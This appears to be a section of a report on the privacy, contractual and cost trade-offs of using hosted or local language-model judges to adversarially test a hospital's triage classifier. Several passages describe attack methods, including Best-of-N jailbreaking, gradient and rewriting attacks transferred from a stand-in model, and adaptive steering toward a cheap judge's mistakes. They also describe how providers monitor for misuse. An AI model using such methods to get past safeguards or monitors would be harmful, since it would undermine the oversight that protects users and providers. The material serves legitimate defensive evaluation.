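Anthropic's pages differ on how long the company keeps ordinary prompts. One gives a limit of 30 days, while according to another, the company doesn't keep prompts or answers by default, except for its strongest models. A hospital should plan for 30 days unless its contract sets a shorter period.

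Zero data retention has exceptions at each company. At OpenAI, it doesn't cover images that a filter flags as possible child abuse, which OpenAI must report by law. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing first, and its staff may then read what its filters flag. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

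The agreements do not cover some features. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude half-price batches, because a batch has to stay on the provider's servers until the customer collects it. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days. OpenAI also excludes its evaluation service, file uploads and fine-tuning, and may keep data from these features until the customer deletes it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow caching under zero retention, so a hospital can keep the saving from a cached rubric. Anthropic holds the processed text only in memory. OpenAI may keep it, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Google caches by default and, for some models, may write the processed text to disk, but customers can turn off disk storage and keep the cache in memory. OpenAI's free moderation model stores nothing even without a special agreement, which makes it an easy choice for screening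 chatbot answers where its categories fit.

The strongest models can have stricter data retention rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data to be kept for at least 30 days for every version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every cloud platform, although some customers can get exemptions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are not on the list, so a hospital that insists on zero retention can still choose between a large and a small Anthropic judge.

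The same model can also come with different terms from different sellers. A hospital with zero retention at OpenAI can use GPT-6 Luna without OpenAI storing its prompts. If the hospital buys Luna through Google Cloud instead, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the project gets an exemption. Google's standard terms for Opus 5.5 do not include this logging.

### Do providers keep adversarial text for longer?

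Hosted providers may keep a prompt for longer if their filters flag it. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a flag extends the maximum storage period from 30 days to two years, and Anthropic keeps the classifier scores for up to seven years. Google Cloud, which otherwise only caches prompts temporarily, may log a flagged prompt for 90 days, and authorised employees can read the log. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and a large hospital may well have such an agreement.

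Tests for harmful answers are obvious candidates for flags because much of their text is harmful. Most of the hospital's messages are not obvious candidates, except for some about overdoses or self-harm. The pattern of requests may also look suspicious. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that only shows up across many requests. This attack sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and an adversarial test produces the same pattern even when its purpose is legitimate.

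Anthropic uses the example to justify storing data for its strongest models. It does not say that its filters would flag thousands of near copies of a harmless message. None of the three companies gives a flagging rate for evaluations in its terms, so the rate for the hospital's calls is unknown.

Even a low rate could affect many patients. Suppose a provider flags one judge call in 2,000. The hospital's million calls would produce 500 flagged prompts. Each patient's message appears in 2,000 calls, so if flags are independent, the chance that the provider flags at least one of them is

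1 − (1 − 1/2,000)<sup>2,000</sup>

or 63%. About 316 of the 500 patients would then have a message in storage for up to two years under Anthropic's terms. Flags would probably cluster on certain messages instead, which would affect fewer patients. But those patients might be the ones who wrote about suicide or drugs.

A flagged message may go unread. For its strongest models, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers access these messages, and it records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The important question for the hospital is whether its contract covers this storage and review, because both are part of the service it is buying.

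### When a court overrides the storage period

All of these limits make exceptions for legal obligations, such as court orders. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright lawsuits against the company. The order covered ChatGPT's consumer plans and API customers without zero-retention agreements. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

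OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved. In November, the judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

If a hospital had run its test through an ordinary API account in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept prompts that the hospital expected it to delete by July, because of a dispute unrelated to the hospital. Customers with zero retention were protected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

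### When a US hospital may use a hosted judge

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to share identifiable patient information with a company that processes it on the hospital's behalf, called a business associate, if the two sign a business associate agreement. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, this contract must limit what the company can do with the data, require it to protect them and report breaches, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the data if feasible. HIPAA doesn't require it to delete each prompt immediately.

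The hospital also needs a permitted purpose. The Privacy Rule allows the use of patient information for quality assessment and improvement, which should cover a test of the hospital's own triage classifier. If the main aim is to produce generalisable knowledge, such as results for publication, the test is research. The hospital then generally needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board, even if the calls to the judge are the same.

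Suppose the hospital wants Haiku 5.5 to judge rewordings of real patient messages as part of quality improvement. It can do this lawfully as follows:

1. It signs Anthropic's business associate agreement and turns on the HIPAA settings for its API account. Eligible organisations can do both online if they accept the standard contract.
2. It sends only the text that the judge needs. Names and record numbers don't help a model compare two descriptions of chest pain, and the Privacy Rule generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary.
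3. It uses Anthropic's ordinary message service, where the agreement covers caching and reasoning. It doesn't use batches or the test page in Anthropic's web console, which fall outside the agreement.
4. It keeps patient details out of the template that fixes the format of the judge's answers. Anthropic stores these templates separately, without the protections that prompts receive.

These restrictions cost almost nothing, since the batch discount would save only $1.60 on the final scoring, even with Opus 5.5.

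The same calls from an ordinary API account would not be covered. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* tells customers not to submit patient information through an account that has neither the HIPAA settings nor zero retention. With the HIPAA settings on, the service rejects requests for most features the agreement doesn't cover. Under zero retention it usually accepts them, so a successful request doesn't prove that the agreement covers it.

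OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* similarly restricts patient information to approved accounts and to services eligible for zero retention. It excludes third-party services, so a hospital can't assume its agreement with OpenAI also covers a tool that passes messages to another company.

A business associate agreement makes it lawful for a hospital to share patients' messages with a hosted provider, but the messages could still leak. A hospital that doesn't want to accept that risk may choose a local model even where the law permits a hosted one.

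### What European rules add

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the hospital as the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider as its processor. Under Article 28, the two need a contract that restricts the provider to the hospital's documented instructions. The contract must also cover confidentiality, security, further processors, and what happens to the data when the service ends. Health data need an additional legal ground under Article 9. A large test on patient messages may also require an impact assessment under Article 35.

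If a provider uses the data for its own purposes, Article 28 treats it as a controller for that use. Safety monitoring is hard to classify because the provider does it partly to protect itself and third parties. A European hospital should therefore find out which role the provider claims when it keeps or reviews flagged messages, and check that the hospital's legal basis covers this.

Sending data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis. The European Commission decided in 2023 that US companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework offer adequate protection, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that decision in September 2025. To send data to other companies, hospitals commonly rely on standard contractual clauses and have to assess whether the receiving country's law undermines those clauses.

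Processing the data within Europe avoids much of this work. OpenAI offers storage and processing there to customers who have one of its approved retention arrangements. In several other regions, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, it offers storage only, so the model may run elsewhere. A hospital could wrongly assume that "data residency" covers processing as well as storage.

Anthropic's own service has no European option. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the US as the only storage location and US or worldwide as the choices for processing. Customers who need European processing have to use a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes regional endpoints that keep both storage and processing in a chosen area. Li, an engineer at Google Cloud, announced European and US endpoints for Claude on Google's platform.

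### When a data-use agreement rules out a provider

Researchers often test medical models on existing datasets, which have their own rules. MIMIC-IV, for example, contains records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. HIPAA no longer restricts these records because identifying details have been removed, but researchers who want them must still complete training and sign a data-use agreement with PhysioNet, which distributes the data. They promise not to try to identify patients or to share access with anyone else.

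Suppose a researcher at the hospital wants to run the adversarial test on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge through OpenAI's API. PhysioNet's 2023 notice *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* treats sending the data through the APIs of companies like OpenAI as sharing it with a third party, which the researcher's agreement with PhysioNet prohibits. A business associate agreement between the hospital and OpenAI wouldn't help, because PhysioNet is not a party to it.

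The notice allows some hosted models. It suggests Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, if the researcher opts out of human review, and Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies. Whether a service is acceptable depends on who can see the data and under what contract. After checking PhysioNet's current guidance, the researcher could use one of these services or run the judge locally.

The hospital may send identifiable messages to Anthropic because HIPAA, which protects patients who can be identified, has a standard contract for sharing their data. The researcher may not send even de-identified summaries to OpenAI because the data-use agreement forbids it. Such an agreement can be stricter than HIPAA, since the owner of a dataset may attach almost any condition to its use.

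### How test questions leak

Sharing confidential test questions with a provider can make them less useful, even when it harms no one's privacy. If the provider trains a model on them, that model's later scores may reflect memory instead of ability. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 255 papers that used OpenAI's closed models and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks to the company in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

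The audit's count measures exposure. The audit couldn't establish which examples OpenAI used, because outsiders can't inspect the company's training data. Much of the risk came from ChatGPT's web interface, where the terms allowed training on users' conversations. A researcher who sends the same questions through a business API today has a contractual promise that the provider won't train on them.

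Some benchmark designers don't want to rely on such promises. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and keeps two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. It tests hosted models on the "semi-private" set, because testing them means sending the puzzles to their providers. It reserves the fully private set for a competition whose entries run without internet access. If the semi-private puzzles leaked and raised a hosted model's score, the private set would still be clean.

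A hosted judge can expose more of a test than a hosted target. The target receives only the question, whereas the judge often receives the question, the correct answer and the scoring rubric. If the target and the judge come from different companies, test material also reaches two providers instead of one. A local judge prevents this extra exposure when the target has to be hosted, so test designers can have good reason to use one even when no personal data are involved.

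### What providers forbid

Providers restrict some activities involved in adversarial testing. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits users from deliberately bypassing its models' safeguards to get harmful output unless they are authorised to do so. This rule mainly affects tests that attack a hosted model. The hospital attacks its own classifier and uses the hosted model only to compare messages, so the rule is much less of a concern for it.

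Providers can suspend accounts for submitting harmful queries, even when the model is only asked to judge them. Schwinn and colleagues report in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that this happened frequently, which is partly why their audit left out hosted models. They don't report how many accounts they lost or which companies suspended them, so a suspension rate can't be calculated from their report.

They also warn that an interrupted run could bias the results. If a provider suspends a tester's account for sending the most harmful answers, the missing verdicts will disproportionately be for the attacks that worked best, and the target will look safer than it is. To reduce this risk, the tester can submit the answers in random order and save each verdict as it arrives.

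A suspension can also affect work outside the test. Google Cloud may respond to severe or repeated abuse by removing a customer's access to its AI platform or to other cloud services. Google may also contact developers about their use of Gemini or temporarily limit their access. A hospital would take an unnecessary risk by testing harmful prompts in the account that runs its appointment system. It should ask the provider for written permission and use a separate account, though a separate account may not help if the provider acts against the whole organisation.

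Approved-access programmes give some testers more freedom but can also bring closer monitoring. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved partners and runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work. When a customer turns on the programme's access for Opus 5.5 through Google Cloud, Google starts logging all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, which it doesn't do for other uses of that model. A security team with confidential findings may therefore have to choose between looser filters and having less of its data stored.

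Contracts can also limit how a tester trains a local judge. The best small judges described earlier learned partly or wholly from the verdicts of hosted models. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, except for classifiers that the customer didn't distribute or sell. A hospital that kept its judge in-house could have relied on that exception, but a team that planned to publish the weights would have needed to check whether the terms allowed it. Anyone who trains a judge this way should check the provider's current terms before collecting the verdicts.

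### Ways to keep the data private

Removing identifiers is the oldest of the alternatives. HIPAA's "safe harbor" method lists 18 kinds of information to remove, including names, telephone numbers, most place names, ages over 89 and all parts of dates except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone. Under a second method, an expert must judge that the risk of identification is very small.

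Identifying details are difficult to remove from free text. A patient might write, "I'm the only midwife in Alder Creek and my chest has been tight since 3 March." A program can easily find the date and probably the town, but it may miss that the patient's occupation could identify them. OpenAI has released an open-weight model for finding and redacting personal information, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). A hospital can run such a model on its own machines, so the original message never leaves them.

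The hospital should redact each message once, before the search begins, and attack the redacted version. A person can then check 500 messages instead of a million rewordings. At two minutes per message and $75 an hour, checking takes about 17 hours and costs $1,250, almost eight times the price of the million judge calls on Haiku. If the checks miss an identifier in 1% of messages, the provider receives five patients' details, each in up to 2,000 requests.

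Redaction can also change what the test measures. If "since 3 March" becomes "since [DATE]", the classifier can no longer work out how long the pain has lasted. The hospital could write "for two days" instead, if that is accurate, and should confirm that the classifier still labels the redacted message correctly before starting the attack.

Under the GDPR, data in which codes replace names is still personal data for the hospital, because the hospital can link the codes to patients. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the same data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Whether an AI provider is such a recipient depends on the text and on what other information the provider can link to it.

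A hospital can also use a private cloud arrangement, in which a cloud company it already trusts hosts the model. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data and Amazon's contract applies, so an agreement with Anthropic is not enough. Alternatively, the hospital can rent a server with a graphics processor and run an open-weight model on it. The cloud company then has no need to read the prompts, but it still stores or processes patient data, so a US hospital needs a business associate agreement with it.

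Anthropic and OpenAI have each developed a way to monitor for misuse without holding the text themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for suspicious patterns across requests and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. OpenAI's *Private Safety Processing* is similar. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or responses behind it.

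OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the new system was introduced because earlier checks compatible with zero retention looked at each interaction separately, but some serious risks only become visible across several. For adversarial testers, these systems make the provider less likely to store their data for long. But a run with thousands of near copies may still trigger a signal, and the provider can still enforce its usage policy.

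Confidential computing is designed to prevent a server's operator from reading the data on it. The processor encrypts its working memory and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. The hospital's program checks the attestation and sends the patient's message only if the software is the expected version. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre processors support this.

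The protection that confidential computing offers depends on both the software and the hardware. An attestation shows which program is running, but if that program logs prompts, memory encryption won't stop it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. Confidential computing makes it much harder for a cloud company's staff to read messages, but it can't guarantee protection from someone with physical access to the servers.

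A local model, such as Keeman and Keeman's mental-health judge, isn't subject to a hosted provider's terms. If a contract or the owner of the data forbids all outside processing, a local model is the only option that doesn't require new permission. A small judge can run on fairly modest hardware, and no provider can suspend the account partway through a test.

### Why a local judge still needs access controls

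Running a model locally shifts responsibility for the data to the hospital's own staff. HIPAA's Security Rule requires controls on who can open electronic patient records and a way to examine how people use them, on a research server as much as on the main records system. The server should accept connections only from the test program and the people who run it. A model server set up for an experiment and left open to the hospital network could expose more data than a hosted service with a good contract.

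The logs can be larger and more sensitive than the dataset. A million judge calls of about 1,520 tokens each produce roughly six gigabytes of text, at four characters per token. Each of the 500 messages appears in 2,000 entries, alongside rewordings that a search for the patient's name may not find. Ordinary backups could copy the log file to systems where few people know it contains patient data, and those copies could survive after the hospital deletes the originals.

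For most attempts, the hospital can log only a case number, the model version, the verdict and the time. It can add a fingerprint of the text to detect duplicates, but should compute it with a secret key. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and check whether its fingerprint matches. The hospital should keep the full text of rewordings that flip the label, because the nurse has to read them and a future judge may have to score them again. It should keep that text in a separate, encrypted store and set a deletion date for the store before the test begins.

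Error reports need the same care, because a program that fails on a message may copy the whole message into the report and send it to an outside monitoring company. To check for this, the hospital can block the server's internet connection, run the test on invented messages, and see which programs try to connect.

If the hospital trains its judge on real messages, the model may memorise parts of them, and an attacker with a copy of the model may be able to recover those parts. The hospital should either treat such a judge as patient data and not publish it, or train it on invented messages instead.

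## Combining a cheap local model with a large hosted one

A tester can divide the judging between a small local model and a large hosted one. If the local model gives 95% of the hospital's million verdicts and Claude Opus 5.5 gives the rest, the total cost is $421 instead of $6,400. But in most published tests of this arrangement, between a fifth and three-quarters of cases went to the larger model, not 5%. The cases sent to Opus also contain patients' words, so the arrangement saves money but doesn't solve the privacy problem.

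### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge reads every case and gives a verdict with a confidence score, usually the probability it assigns to its answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise a larger judge reads the case afresh, and its verdict replaces the first one. If a share *p* of cases goes to the larger judge,

cost per call = *c*<sub>small</sub> + *p* × *c*<sub>large</sub>

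At the prices given earlier, a call costs about 0.01 cents on an 8-billion-parameter local judge at half utilisation and 0.64 cents on Opus. Including $1,200 of setup, the cascade costs less than Opus alone over the first million calls if *p* is below about 80%.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built such a cascade from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The cascade reached 80.2% at 21.5% of GPT-4's cost, and a version without GPT-4 reached 80.3% at 12.6%. Part of the saving came from giving no verdict when even the last judge's confidence was too low, which happened in 22% of cases with GPT-4 and 32% without it. In an adversarial test, a person would have to judge those cases.

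Most of the 2026 tests use Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. At its listed price of $0.042 per million input tokens, the hospital's million calls would cost $63. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) runs Jev before GPT-6 Astra to choose the better of two answers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) uses the same pair of models to decide whether a document supports a claim, which is closer to the hospital's question about meaning.

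| Task | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Share passed on | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| Difficult correctness questions | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets of correctness questions | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |
| Whether a document supports a claim | 73.8% | 74.1% | about a third | 33% |

The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy or came within a point of it on all four tasks, but the saving depended on how often Jev's confidence was high enough to settle a case without GPT-6. A first judge that is close to guessing saves little or nothing because it forwards most cases. One such model sent 90% to 100% of cases to the larger model, according to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

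Jev is hosted, so these results don't show that a local model can do the same job. Li and colleagues also tried open-weight models on their own machines as the first judge. With Qwen3.5-27B, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only 55% of the fee on ordinary preferences and 19% on the difficult questions, not counting the cost of running the local model. With Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score answers, the cascade saved 78% and 34% but was 6.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 on the difficult questions. Perplexity's Decider, a newer open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, works like Jev. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found it significantly less accurate than cheap hosted judges in only 5 of 27 comparisons. They used it through Perplexity's service, but a hospital could download it.

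The two studies disagree about whether using Jev's confidence to choose which cases to pass on works better than choosing at random. Do Rosario and Atef passed on about the same share of claims at random and got the same accuracy for slightly less money. Li and colleagues found that, for the same spending, accuracy was 90.2% when cases were chosen by confidence and 89.0% when they were chosen at random. Their comparison was much more likely to detect a gap of that size because it covered 4,850 cases, compared with 495 in the other study.

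### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

The threshold has to be set using cases that people have labelled. Suppose nurses label 200 pairs of messages, and the hospital wants at most 5% of the local judge's accepted verdicts to be wrong. The hospital starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it counts the errors among the accepted verdicts and calculates a 90% upper confidence limit for the true error rate.

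| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.90 | 180 | 6 | 3.3% | 5.8% |

The hospital stops at 0.95 because at 0.90 the upper limit exceeds 5%. At 0.95, it sends a quarter of the cases to the hosted model. If it had looked only at the observed rate, it would have chosen 0.90 and sent a tenth.

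Jung and colleagues propose this procedure, with about 500 labels. On a set of summaries, it met a target of 90% agreement with people in 91% of repeated trials. Choosing by the observed rate met the target in 48% to 79% of trials, depending on the judge. Li and colleagues use a similar rule that compares the cascade with the large judge. With about 100 labels, their rule cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

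A cascade also depends on the quality of its confidence scores. Jung and colleagues found that judges overestimate how often people will agree with them. They got better scores by asking the judge the same question up to five times, each time with examples from a different annotator, and averaging the probabilities. But the cascade that asked five times cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per case.

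A threshold that works on one kind of case can fail on another. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, Li and colleagues had to send the hosted model 90% of the difficult questions, 11% of the factual answers and none of the ordinary preferences. In another test, a threshold chosen on 96 pairs, only 32 of them difficult, lowered accuracy on difficult pairs by 4.8 points. The hospital should therefore take its labelled pairs from its own attack rather than from a public dataset.

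Even then, the guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the labelled ones. An adaptive attack that uses the verdicts breaks this condition by steering towards the local judge's mistakes. *False Floors* (2026) considers the extreme case for systems that send risky user requests to a stronger model. If an attacker can always steer a request to the cheap model, the cascade is only as safe as that model. To limit such steering, the hospital can withhold the local judge's scores from the attacker, label a new sample partway through the search, and reset the threshold if the error rate has risen.

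### Errors that a cascade never passes on

If the small judge gives a wrong label with high confidence, the case is never sent to the large judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured this on chatbot answers that people had labelled harmful or harmless. With a threshold of 0.93, Jev would have sent 19.4% of answers to the large judge, but it labelled 30 of the 267 harmful ones safe with high confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced these misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but increased the share sent to the large judge to 63% of all answers. At Opus prices, that change would raise the hospital's bill for the large judge from about $1,240 to $4,030.

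All of Jev's confident errors in that test were missed successes, which do less damage in a long search than false ones. On claims and documents, however, the cascade wrongly accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6, although their overall accuracy was almost the same. If the hospital's cascade were also five percentage points more likely than Opus to accept a rewording that changes the meaning, nurses would have to reject about 800 more false successes, at a cost of $2,000.

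A larger judge might not have corrected Jev's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the verdicts of three hosted language models on the answers where Jev was most confidently wrong. In 96% of cases, the hosted model gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that began with Jev was more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. In a small audit by Lee and colleagues, Jev confidently passed ten answers whose final human label was "harmful". GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

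Some of these may not be errors. The two annotators in the audit often disagreed (kappa 0.21) and never both called any of the ten harmful. Most of the confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined were also on cases where human raters were split. Both results are consistent with judges making the same systematic errors, but also with labels being close to arbitrary on borderline cases.

A cascade's own records can't reveal confident errors, because nothing rechecks the small judge's confident verdicts. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, show how much such records can understate the error rate. They had a small model solve mathematics problems and a larger one check the solutions, then repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections. The checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14%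 to 32%. The experiment ran only once and the retraining made the small model worse, but the gap existed before any retraining. A hospital that uses a cascade therefore needs nurses to check a random sample of the verdicts that the local judge accepted, as well as the difficult cases.

### A vote among small judges

A panel replaces one large judge with several small ones from different companies and takes the majority verdict or the average score. Its cost per call is the sum of its members' costs. Three 8-billion-parameter judges on the hospital's rented processor would cost about $303 for a million verdicts, less than a twentieth of the price of Opus. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed the design and reported that a panel of three smaller models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did and cost less than a seventh as much.

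Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If instead 5% of cases fool all three and their errors on the other cases are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%, even though each judge is still wrong on 10%. Adding more judges with the same weakness can't bring the rate below 5%.

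Judges from different companies share many errors, as Kohli's finding that nine judges had the value of two independent votes suggested. In safety data, of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and another guard model, WildGuard, missed 16. Lee and colleagues calculate that Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of the 30 if the errors were independent. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined their judges into juries, no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. The advantage over GPT-4 that Verga and colleagues reported may therefore not carry over to newer judges.

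Averaging judges' scores can hide a failure that a majority vote would catch. If two judges give a reply 2 out of 5 and a lenient third gives it 5, the average is 3, which may not count as a failure. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini scored the handling of crises almost 1.9 points higher than a psychologist did. It also found failures to keep proper boundaries in 5.4% of the relevant replies, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Leniency like this raises an equal-weight average. For rare and serious failures, it is safer to send a reply to a person if any judge flags it, although this produces more false alarms.

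A panel can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, using disagreement among its members as the sign of uncertainty. But cases that fool the whole panel produce no disagreement, so the cascade would still accept the panel's wrong verdicts.

### Searching on a stand-in and confirming on the hosted system

When the target itself is hosted, the tester can run the search against a similar local model and send only the final candidates to the real target. With *N* attempts on the stand-in and *K* final candidates,

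cost = *N* × *c*<sub>local</sub> + *K* × *c*<sub>hosted</sub>

Suppose the hospital's triage classifier were Opus, reading 500 tokens and writing 20 for each message. Testing a million attempts directly on Opus would cost $2,400. Testing them on an 8-billion-parameter stand-in would cost about $35, and confirming one rewording of each of the 500 messages on Opus would add $1.20.

A rewording that misleads the hosted classifier and keeps the meaning reveals a real weakness, even if the search used only the local stand-in. A failed rewording does not rule out others that would succeed, because the search targeted the stand-in's weaknesses rather than the hosted classifier's. The share of messages with a confirmed success is therefore a lower bound on the attack success rate against the hosted classifier.

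Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much less often an attack can succeed when it is transferred from a small model to a larger one. They treated Qwen3-8B, an open model, as if it were closed, and ran a gradient attack on a much smaller stand-in. Within ten queries, the attack succeeded on 99% of requests on the stand-in and 15% on Qwen3-8B. They report no direct attack on Qwen3-8B, but iterative rewriting succeeded on 98% of requests against the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. A tester who saw only the 15% could easily have concluded that Qwen3-8B was fairly robust. The paper's methods and results describe different stand-ins, so the 15% is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of its size.

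To find out what the stand-in misses, the hospital can also take a random sample of messages and search for successful rewordings directly on the hosted system. Searching on 25 messages, with 2,000 attempts each, would cost $120. If the direct search succeeded on ten of them and the transferred rewordings worked on only two of those ten, the cheap method would be missing most of the weaknesses.

A tester can save on judging in the same way, by using a local judge to guide the search and a large hosted judge to check the rewordings it accepts. This removes some false successes but can't recover good rewordings that the local judge rejected.

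### Calibrating a local judge on invented cases

The large model can also help before the test, without seeing any real messages:

1. Staff write invented patient messages, or have a model generate them, along with rewordings that keep or change the meaning.
2. The large hosted model judges each pair, and nurses check a sample of its verdicts.
3. The hospital uses the corrected verdicts to train the local judge or choose its prompt.
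4. The local judge runs on real messages inside the hospital.

With *M* invented pairs, calls to the large model cost *M* × *c*<sub>large</sub> before the test, and calls to the small model cost *N* × *c*<sub>small</sub> during it. Five thousand pairs would cost $32 on Opus. *JailMeter* trained its small judge on a similar number of examples.

*aipsy-judge* is close to this design. Its conversations came from 20 handwritten scenarios, so hosted models could score every reply without access to a real user's words. But its published scores come from those scripted conversations, so they don't show how well it would judge real ones.

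Invented messages may differ from real ones in the features that confuse a judge. Real patients use far more colloquialisms than physicians writing scenarios do. A judge trained on tidy invented messages could do well on similar ones and fail on a message like "left arm's gone to sleep lol". A confidence threshold set using invented messages could also be wrong for real ones. The hospital can check for both problems without sending any data out by having its nurses label 200 real pairs and comparing the local judge's verdicts with theirs.

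De-identified messages would be more realistic than invented ones, but they may still contain identifying details, as described earlier, and some data-use agreements forbid sending even de-identified messages to a provider.

Each judgment can also be divided into steps. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B to extract the relevant facts from long professional documents, and GPT-4o to compare them with the facts in a reference answer. When Qwen did the comparison as well, its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88. In the hospital's test, a local model could reduce each message to a list of symptoms and durations, and the hosted judge would compare only the lists. Less of the patient's text would leave the hospital, but the lists would still be health information, and the hosted judge would miss any symptom the local model left out.

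### The 500-message test with each design

The table shows what these designs cost for the hospital's million judge calls, without caching or reasoning. Every row includes $1,000 for nurses to check 400 verdicts, and rows with a local model also include $1,200 for setup. In the cascades, 200 of the checked verdicts are used to set the threshold, and the other 200 come from verdicts that the small judge accepted.

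| Design | Judging | Total | Patients' text sent to a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 for everything | $6,400 | $7,400 | All 500 messages |
| Haiku 5.5 for everything | $160 | $1,160 | All 500 messages |
| Local judge for everything | $101 | $2,301 | None |
| Local judge, with 5% passed to Opus | $421 | $2,621 | Up to 500 messages |
| Haiku, with 5% passed to Opus | $480 | $1,480 | All 500 messages |
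| Panel of three local judges | $303 | $2,503 | None |
| Local judge, with Opus confirming one rewording per message | $104 | $2,304 | Up to 500 messages |
| Local judge calibrated on 5,000 invented pairs | $133 | $2,333, plus writing and training | None |

The local cascade costs about a third as much as using Opus for everything and $320 more than using the local judge alone. At $2.50 per check, Opus would have to prevent at least 128 false successes to cover the extra $320. But it is optimistic to assume that the local judge would send only 5% of cases to Opus. If it sent 31%, as Jev did across Li and colleagues' first two tasks, the total would be $4,285. At 74%, it would be $7,037, almost as much as using Opus for everything.

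For the hospital, the line of code that checks whether the label flipped is a cheaper first stage than any model. If Opus read only the rewordings that pass this check, for $128, the total would be $1,128, less than half the cost of any design in the table that uses a local model. Cascades make more financial sense in chatbot tests, where a judge has to read every answer.

A low escalation rate protects privacy very little. Escalating five percent of a million calls sends 50,000 to the hosted model, an average of 100 for each of the 500 messages. Unless the uncertain cases cluster on a few messages, nearly every patient's words still reach the provider. Confirming only the final candidates on a hosted model sends fewer copies, but each copy still contains a patient's message. If no patient text may leave the hospital, it can't use either design, or a panel with even one hosted member.

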